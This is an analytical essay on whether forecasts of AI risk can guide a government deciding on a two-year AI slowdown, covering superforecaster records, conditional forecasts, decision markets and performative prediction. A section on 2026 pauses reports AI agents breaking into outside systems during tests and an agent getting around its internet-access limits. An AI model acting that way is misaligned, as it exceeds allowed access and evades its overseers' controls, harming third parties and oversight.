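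Investment may not deserve its high rating under RAND's own criterion of independence. The companies that spend the most on AI also publish some of the earliest dates for transformative AI, so their spending isn't independent evidence for their forecasts. A company might also spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it thinks transformative AI is unlikely.

Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between surveys, prediction markets and models as a strong signal, but they also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. When OpenAI releases an impressive model, researchers, traders and modellers all hear about it in the same week. If their forecasts then move in the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had relied on different information.

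A government considering a two-year slowdown would want to know whether dangerous systems are likely to arrive during the delay and how much the economy would lose by waiting. RAND gave low ratings to the two signals that bear on these questions. Its ratings suggest that the government can be fairly confident that AI is advancing quickly but should not rely on anyone's answer to either question.

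### From short questions to transformative AI

No forecast of AI's transformative effects has come due, so anyone deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust has to judge from shorter-range questions. Superforecasters and experts disagree widely about the long-range risks. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9 and 20 percent.

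These numbers may partly reflect who took part and how the institute asked the questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The effect is probably much smaller for practised forecasters, but nobody had tested that.

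The main argument for judging long-range forecasts by short-range results is that some skill carries over. Most superforecasters had earned their reputation on politics and economics, and in the tournament both they and the experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* adds that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been remarkably regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. Someone who understands such a trend could be right about both 2025 and 2040.

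Short questions can also test the beliefs behind a long-range forecast. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely because AI would remain poor at mathematics has lost a reason for thinking so. We can put this more precisely by comparing two forecasters, A and B, whom we consider equally trustworthy at first. After seeing the short-range results, our odds in favour of A should be

$$\frac{P(\text{results} \mid A)}{P(\text{results} \mid B)}$$

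The results on the four AI questions favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but by only 2 or 3 to 1 if they all reflected a single surprise. Averaging the two groups' extinction estimates with these odds as weights gives 2.3 percent at 3 to 1 and almost 3 percent at 65 to 1, compared with 1.7 percent when both groups are trusted equally. Even if skill on short-range questions carries over completely to extinction forecasts, the short-range results don't quite double the estimate.

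That calculation assumes that people who are right about benchmarks are more likely to be right about extinction, but the tournament gives little support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero.

The 38 questions measure skill poorly, which weakens this result. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as 0.1. That is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The institute says only that short-range accuracy provides limited evidence so far about whose assessments of long-range risk are most credible.

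A more serious difficulty is that people who disagree about AI outcomes by the end of the century can still agree about next year's. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks, and that those most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same probabilities to every short-range outcome, the ratio above is exactly 1 whatever happens, so short-range questions, however many, cannot show which of them is right about extinction.

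In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long range. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when no result would embarrass them. The same behaviour would fit a sincere belief that danger comes only with much more capable systems, so it doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong. But it does mean that their short-range record isn't evidence that their long-range forecasts are accurate.

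Scoring forecasts over short periods also favours people who expect nothing unusual. Suppose the true chance of some drastic change is 5 percent a year. One forecaster correctly gives it a 14 percent chance of happening within three years, and another says it will never happen. There is an 86 percent chance that the change doesn't come in that time, in which case the second forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first gets 0.02. A government that chose its advisers by their scores would most likely choose the wrong one. The simple rules that did so well in the tournament have this weakness, since predicting no change scores well until the change people worry about happens.

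The institute also tried to identify good long-range forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. It asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. The best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But someone who predicts other people's opinions well may share their mistakes, and the common opinion about AI benchmarks in 2022 was badly wrong.

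More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on economic effects, such as the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, which would be almost no evidence about which group to believe.

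## Whether forecasts can show what difference a decision makes

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use a weather forecast directly, because she knows what umbrellas do and carrying one doesn't change the weather. But a farmer deciding whether to pay for cloud seeding also needs to know whether seeding would raise the chance of rain, and he can't learn that from even a perfect forecast that the chance is 30 percent.

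A government considering a two-year AI slowdown is in the farmer's position. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe also includes a guess about what the government will do. If she expects a slowdown and thinks it will reduce the risk, she would give a higher probability if there were no slowdown.

Even if a government asks a forecaster for two conditional forecasts, one for a world with a slowdown and one for a world without, both can be accurate and still lead the government to the wrong decision.

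### Accurate conditional forecasts that mislead

Suppose half of the worlds we might be in are alarming, with dangerous AI systems and frequent accidents, and the other half are calm. Governments are more likely to pause AI development in the alarming worlds.

| World | Share of worlds | Chance of a pause | Risk of catastrophe without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50% | 80% | 20% | 15% |
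| Calm | 50% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

A pause lowers the risk in both kinds of world, from 20 to 15 percent in alarming worlds and from 4 to 3 percent in the others. But 80 percent of the worlds with a pause are alarming, so the risk given a pause is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 3 = 12.6 percent. Only 20 percent of the worlds without a pause are alarming, so the risk given no pause is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 percent. A forecaster who reports these two numbers is perfectly calibrated, but an official who subtracts one from the other will wrongly conclude that a pause adds 5.4 points of risk.

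To find the effect of pausing, she has to keep the mix of worlds the same in both calculations. If every government paused, the average risk would be 9 percent, and if none did, it would be 12 percent. So a pause cuts the risk by 3 points on average. Statisticians write P(*o* | do(*a*)) for the causal reading of P(*o* | *a*), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability. If *s* stands for the circumstances that influence both the act and the outcome,

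$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(o \mid a, s)$$

The ordinary conditional probability uses P(*s* | *a*) instead of P(*s*), so it also counts what the act reveals about the circumstances.

The error can also make a pause look more effective than it is. If careful governments prevent accidents and are also quicker to pause, pauses might happen in 20 percent of alarming worlds and 80 percent of calm ones. The risk would then be 5.4 percent given a pause and 16.8 percent given no pause, a gap almost four times the true effect. If pauses instead happened in about 61 percent of alarming worlds and 39 percent of calm ones, both conditional forecasts would be 10.3 percent and the pause would seem to do nothing.

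The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death a little, if at all. Dynomight also considers a forecast of nuclear war if President Trump sends American forces to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Forecasters would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but they would also consider what the order revealed about Trump's state of mind and what else he might do.

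### Betting on the results of a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, so the price roughly indicates how likely traders think it is. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all bets and return the money unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such markets to advise on decisions, and later called their use in government "futarchy". A company's board could open one market on the company's share price if the chief executive is dismissed and another on the share price if he stays, then choose the option with the higher predicted share price.

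*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, argued that prediction markets estimate non-causal probabilities and described a society that errs by relying on them. Dynomight later revived the objection. A market might forecast a company's share price in six months if the board dismisses the chief executive next week. This timing prevents a fall in the price from causing the dismissal, but the dismissal could still reveal something about the board, for instance that its chair hates the chief executive and plans to ruin him by damaging the company.

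Letting the market decide would stop anyone's hidden motives from mattering, but a contract's price could still differ from the chance that it pays out. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is therefore the better choice by one percentage point. The organisers will toss the coin with the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Suppose traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and its owners will collect a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. So before the truth comes out, it is worth paying almost a dollar for a B contract, though the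 coin has only a 59 percent chance of landing heads.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A. The prices were right by the time the market closed, because everyone knew the truth by then. Dynomight therefore proposed a version with no fixed closing time. Each day, the organisers have a 1 in 30 chance of closing the market immediately and an equal chance of revealing the truth about B. Whenever something finally happens, it is equally likely to be either. If *U* is the fair price of a B contract and B trades above A,

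$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41U)$$

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organisers will toss the worse coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both cases. He attributes the bias to decisions that depend on information that comes out after traders set a price. To avoid this, he suggests that organisers announce just beforehand that a decision is about to be made, so that traders know no new information will come out first. Organisers can also allow trading by insiders who know what the decision-makers know. When the timing is uncertain, they can run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

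This works for the coins, but it would be difficult for an AI slowdown. The government might have secret intelligence about a foreign laboratory, and companies might know of accidents they haven't disclosed. Letting their staff trade would bring this information into the price, but it would also let the staff profit from disasters they could help to cause. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on mechanism design, cites a related result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can make money by getting the market to choose a worse option.

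Dynomight also proves that no other way of paying traders solves the problem, as long as the organisers cancel bets when the price is too low. Two traders might agree about what would happen if the policy went ahead, but disagree about how it would have turned out in the cases where the market rejects it. Neither will ever win or lose money on that disagreement, so they have the same reason to buy at any given price. The price therefore can't show which of them is right about the policy as a whole.

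A reader who commented on the post thought this problem was less serious than it sounds. Suppose a hospital runs markets on cancer treatments, and amputating a leg is the best treatment only if a rare test result comes back. Traders can safely buy the amputation contract because they will almost always get their money back, so its price will be too high. But if amputation looked likely to be chosen, they would sell, because they would then be betting on an unnecessary amputation. On this view, the best option can still win even though the prices for unlikely options are unreliable. The two-coin example shows that the market can also lead to the wrong choice, although the loss there is only one percentage point. If the reader is right, a conditional price is least reliable for a policy that nobody expects, such as a sudden two-year slowdown.

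### Randomised decisions

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* criticises Hanson's reply by arguing that traders could create the problem without any outside information. Suppose someone proposes wasting half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only in good times, they will pay more for contracts that pay out if it is approved, and the higher price will lead to approval. Similarly, the market may reject a useful economic bailout because approval would suggest that a crisis is coming. The same could happen to a pause, since it looks worst in the worlds where it is most needed.

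The essay's mathematical model assumes that approval goes with good or bad times and calculates the resulting damage. The essay plausibly explains how such a belief could sustain itself, but it doesn't show that traders usually form one. Its main evidence from practice is a market at Ford in the mid-2000s, where employees bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. Traders may have assumed that any feature management chose to test must have some merit. But Ford seems not to have shown customers some of the features, so the essay rightly treats this evidence as circumstantial.

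Everyone in the debate agrees that making decisions at random removes the correlation between a policy and the circumstances in which it is adopted. If a government flips a coin to decide whether to pause, a pause is equally likely in alarming and calm worlds, and the conditional forecasts become 9 and 12 percent. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites work by Yiling Chen on why decision markets need some such randomness.

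Randomising a few decisions isn't enough if bets on the other decisions also count. Suppose a coin settles 5 percent of the decisions in the earlier example. Pauses then happen in 78.5 percent of alarming worlds and 21.5 percent of calm ones. The risk is 12.4 percent given a pause and 7.4 percent given none, so a pause still looks harmful. A coin would have to settle about 64 percent of the decisions before the conditional forecasts favoured pausing.

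Organisers could instead count only the bets on decisions that the coin settled, and refund the rest. The price should then reflect the effect of the policy even if the coin settles just one decision in a hundred. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this makes manipulation cheap. A bad contractor could raise his firm's price with false bids to win a government contract. He would lose money on those bids only if the coin picked his firm over its one rival, which happens once in 200 decisions. If officials chose the firm with the higher price 80 percent of the time, he could risk losing almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to gain. Honest traders could bid against him, but they would have to tie up as much money for an equally small chance of profit.

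That is a strong objection to markets where somebody stands to gain from the decision, and AI companies would gain or lose billions from a slowdown. The larger obstacle is that no government will decide at random whether to stop AI development for two years. Even if one did, it would get only one result, and nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction. Governments could randomise smaller things, such as which companies get a surprise inspection this year, and count the accidents that follow. They would learn something about inspections, but the effect of a slowdown depends on rivals and on events that happen once.

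### Stating the causal model

A forecaster who can't run an experiment can state what she thinks influences both the decision and the outcome and adjust for it, as researchers do when they estimate effects from observational data. In the opening example, she would estimate the risk with and without a pause separately for alarming and calm worlds. The official could then average the risk with a pause and the risk without one over the same mix of worlds. If he knew he was in an alarming world, he could use only the estimates for alarming worlds.

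*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes that forecasters share such models. A second forecaster could take the first one's breakdown of the problem, put in her own probabilities and see what forecast results. She might also notice something missing, and people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. Two advisers comparing their models of a slowdown might find that they disagree only about how rivals would respond.

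A stated model shows where an estimate comes from, but not whether it is right. If the forecaster leaves out a common cause, such as how careful the leading company is, her adjusted figure will still be biased. No later result will reveal this, because people will observe only what follows from the decision that was actually made. She also needs a source for her numbers about alarming worlds. Climate scientists could get theirs from physics, but nobody has observed how a long pause changes the risk from advanced AI.

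### Conditional trees and the search for warning signs

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find near-term questions whose answers would be most informative about long-term AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would change that estimate. These events form a tree in which each one makes the next more or less likely. The institute turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions.

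Eight forecasters, most of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their extinction forecast if it happened or didn't. Each question's score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average. A question scores well if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and the answer would change the forecast a lot.

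| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting website | 0.28% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Forecasting website | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative than all ten of the popular questions the institute took from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But only eight people made the forecasts, and they spent under a minute on many of them. The method also took a lot of work, with an hour-long interview for each expert and a team to write the questions.

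McCaslin and colleagues say in a footnote that they didn't limit the trees to causal relationships or ask the experts about causes. This doesn't matter to someone looking for warning signs, but it does to someone choosing a policy. Hearing a fire alarm is evidence of a fire, but cutting the alarm's wires won't put the fire out. Similarly, if an AI system froze the bank accounts of a million people, forecasters would have good reason to raise their estimates of the probability of extinction. But by frightening governments into acting, the incident might make extinction less likely than it would have been otherwise.

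The low score for restrictions on computing power is easy to misread for the same reason. The forecasters may have thought restrictions would have little effect, or that restrictions were unlikely. Or they may have expected restrictions to work but to be imposed in worlds that were already dangerous, so that the two effects cancelled out, as in the example where pauses happen in 61 percent of alarming worlds.

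*Metaculus' Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each with two forecasts of extinction, one if the event in question happens and one if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute now lists conditional forecasts about policies among its work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that experts and skilled forecasters estimate how much different policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost. Those are the right questions for a government, but no one can score the answers against what happens, because only one of the policies will be tried.

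### What 22 people couldn't settle

If people disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about the danger, discussion might help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023. The institute chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and paid attention to whether they understood one another. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

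The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, but the sceptics thought it would take far longer to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date for that was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

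The participants also looked for questions that would settle the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 points by about 1.2 points. A government that waits for the experts to agree will therefore probably have to wait beyond 2030.

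The disagreement matters a great deal if a slowdown removes a fixed share of the risk. If it removes a tenth, the worried group's figure implies a cut of 2 percentage points, which would be worthwhile if a catastrophe were more than 50 times as bad as the delay. The sceptics' figure implies a cut of 0.012 points, so the catastrophe would have to be more than 8,000 times as bad. Some sceptics thought a catastrophe could easily be that much worse. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25 percent chance. But the study didn't cover whether slowing down would help, and people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about that.

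### Forecasts that change what they predict

Published forecasts tend to change the events they forecast. This tendency, called reflexivity, makes the effects of a decision even harder to predict. For example, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so warnings had given them a reason to worry less.

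Moore's Law, the best-known case in technology, began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies invested to keep up because they expected competitors to do the same. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues cite it to show that reflexivity can be useful, since a shared forecast helps companies and governments coordinate.

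The same AI forecast can have opposite effects. A prediction that AGI will arrive soon attracts money and talented people, which could bring it closer. It also makes regulation seem urgent to governments, which could delay AGI. A prediction of slow progress may discourage investment or make people complacent. An official who publishes a frightening forecast to win support for a slowdown may therefore persuade investors to speed up development before any law passes.

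Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical form in 2020, under the name "performative prediction". A simple version uses a forecast *f* of catastrophe and a public that takes more precautions when the forecast is higher. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe after publication is

$$g(f) = 0.20 - 0.5f$$

If the forecaster publishes 20 percent, which would be correct if nobody listened, people take precautions and the probability falls to 10 percent. If she then publishes 10 percent, they relax and it rises to 15. If she keeps correcting her forecast, it approaches 13.3 percent, the one number that stays correct after she publishes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction stable. They show that repeated correction leads to a stable prediction under certain conditions, mainly that the public doesn't react too strongly. If each extra point in the forecast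 cut the probability by 1.5 points instead of half a point, her corrections would swing further and further from the stable prediction.

A stable prediction need not have the smallest error. At 13.3 percent, the forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.116. If she publishes 22.5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8.75 percent. Her forecast is then far too high, but her expected score improves to 0.099 because a less likely catastrophe is easier to predict. So when a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts, the scoring rule no longer rewards honesty. In this example, exaggerating would also make people safer, but only until they noticed and stopped believing her.

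Betting markets have the same difficulty when traders can affect the outcome, or when voters read the odds on an election. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites one model in which good results occur only if some of the people whose decisions matter are unlikely to trade. The people with the best information about a company's next AI model also decide when to release it.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some AI companies did pause part of their work, though for weeks rather than years. In July OpenAI found that, during a security test, its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment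 and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models later that month, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies on September 29 is voluntary.

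These pauses followed alarming discoveries, as in the opening example. A forecaster who had heard in June that OpenAI would stop training in August should have become more worried, even if she thought stopping was wise. Anyone who compares months with and without pauses will find more serious incidents around the pauses, but those incidents are why companies paused, so the comparison doesn't show what effect pausing had.

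We also can't tell from the pauses whether rivals benefited. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, soon after OpenAI's broader pause began, but it must have started work on the model long before, so the pause can't have been the reason for it. To measure the effect, we would need to know what OpenAI and Google would have done without the pauses. A few weeks without one company's training are also weak evidence of what two years of limits on every company in a country would do.

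### Which way a slowdown would push the risk

People who favour a long slowdown and people who oppose it often point to the same changes and expect opposite results from them.

| What a slowdown changes | Why the risk might fall | Why the risk might rise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Researchers have longer to learn how to control the next systems | They have to work without the more capable systems they most need to study |
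| Rivals | Other companies and countries slow down too | Less careful rivals catch up or take the lead |
| Computing power | Companies have time to protect their data centres and models | Unused chips pile up, and progress jumps when the limit ends |
| Government | Regulators learn and legislators pass better laws | Developers move abroad or work in secret |
| Useful applications | Fewer people depend on systems that nobody fully understands | Better defences against computer attacks and disease arrive late |

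Even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, the government would still give up *C*, the benefits lost to the delay, including earlier medical treatments and productivity gains. Friederich would expect this mixture of effects, since he thinks attempts to shape the long term are prone to backfire.

How much two years matters depends on what AI does to AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe three positions. If progress stays gradual, weaker systems will cause visible problems before stronger systems arrive, and governments will have time to react without a slowdown. If AI systems take over most AI research, years of progress could happen in months inside a laboratory, before anyone outside notices. A slowdown just before that point might be very valuable, and so might a rival's lead. If bottlenecks such as hardware or data still hold progress back, a slowdown would do less good and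 less harm.

The same report cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that in earlier technological revolutions, power shifted to the countries that spread a new technology through their economies rather than those that invented it. If he is right, a country that paused the training of new models but kept putting existing ones to use might lose little by letting a rival catch up. But his argument is based on technologies that couldn't improve themselves, so it is less reassuring if AI research speeds up suddenly.

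Suppose that a slowdown changes the probability of catastrophe by 2 points, but we don't know in which direction. If *q* is the chance that it lowers the risk, the expected cut in percentage points is

$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2$$

With *q* at 0.6, the expected cut in risk is 0.4 points. At 0.55 it is 0.2 points, at 0.5 it is zero, and at 0.4 the slowdown adds 0.4 points of risk. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, a government needs an expected cut of at least 0.1 points, so it should slow down only if *q* is above 0.525. If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad, *q* must be above 0.75. Nobody's record of forecasting AI is good enough to tell 0.525 from 0.475 on such a question. The expected cut also depends on how large the possible changes in risk are. If the possible increase were 3 points instead of 2, a *q* of 0.6 would give no expected cut.

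A government that knew in advance whether slowing down would help, and slowed down only if it would, would expect a cut of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, three times the benefit of deciding now. It can't find out everything, but it could slow down for six months at first and continue only if rivals followed. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the trigger is other countries' actions rather than AI capabilities. Rivals would know about the condition, which might encourage them to slow down too, or to pretend that they had.

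Under that plan, the main thing to forecast is how rivals will respond, which raises the problem with conditional forecasts again. Suppose that a slowdown helps if rivals match it and does equal harm if they don't, and that relations between the United States and China are equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that the United States has an 80 percent chance of slowing down if relations are good and a 20 percent chance if they are bad, and that China would match a slowdown with a chance of 70 percent if relations are good and 30 percent if they are bad. An American slowdown then makes it 80 percent likely that relations are good, so the chance that China matches it is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent, which would suggest an expected cut of almost half a point. But if the United States slowed down without regard to relations, the chance would be 50 percent and the expected cut would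 be zero. The government would do better to find out whether relations are good, and then use 70 percent if they are and 30 percent if they aren't.
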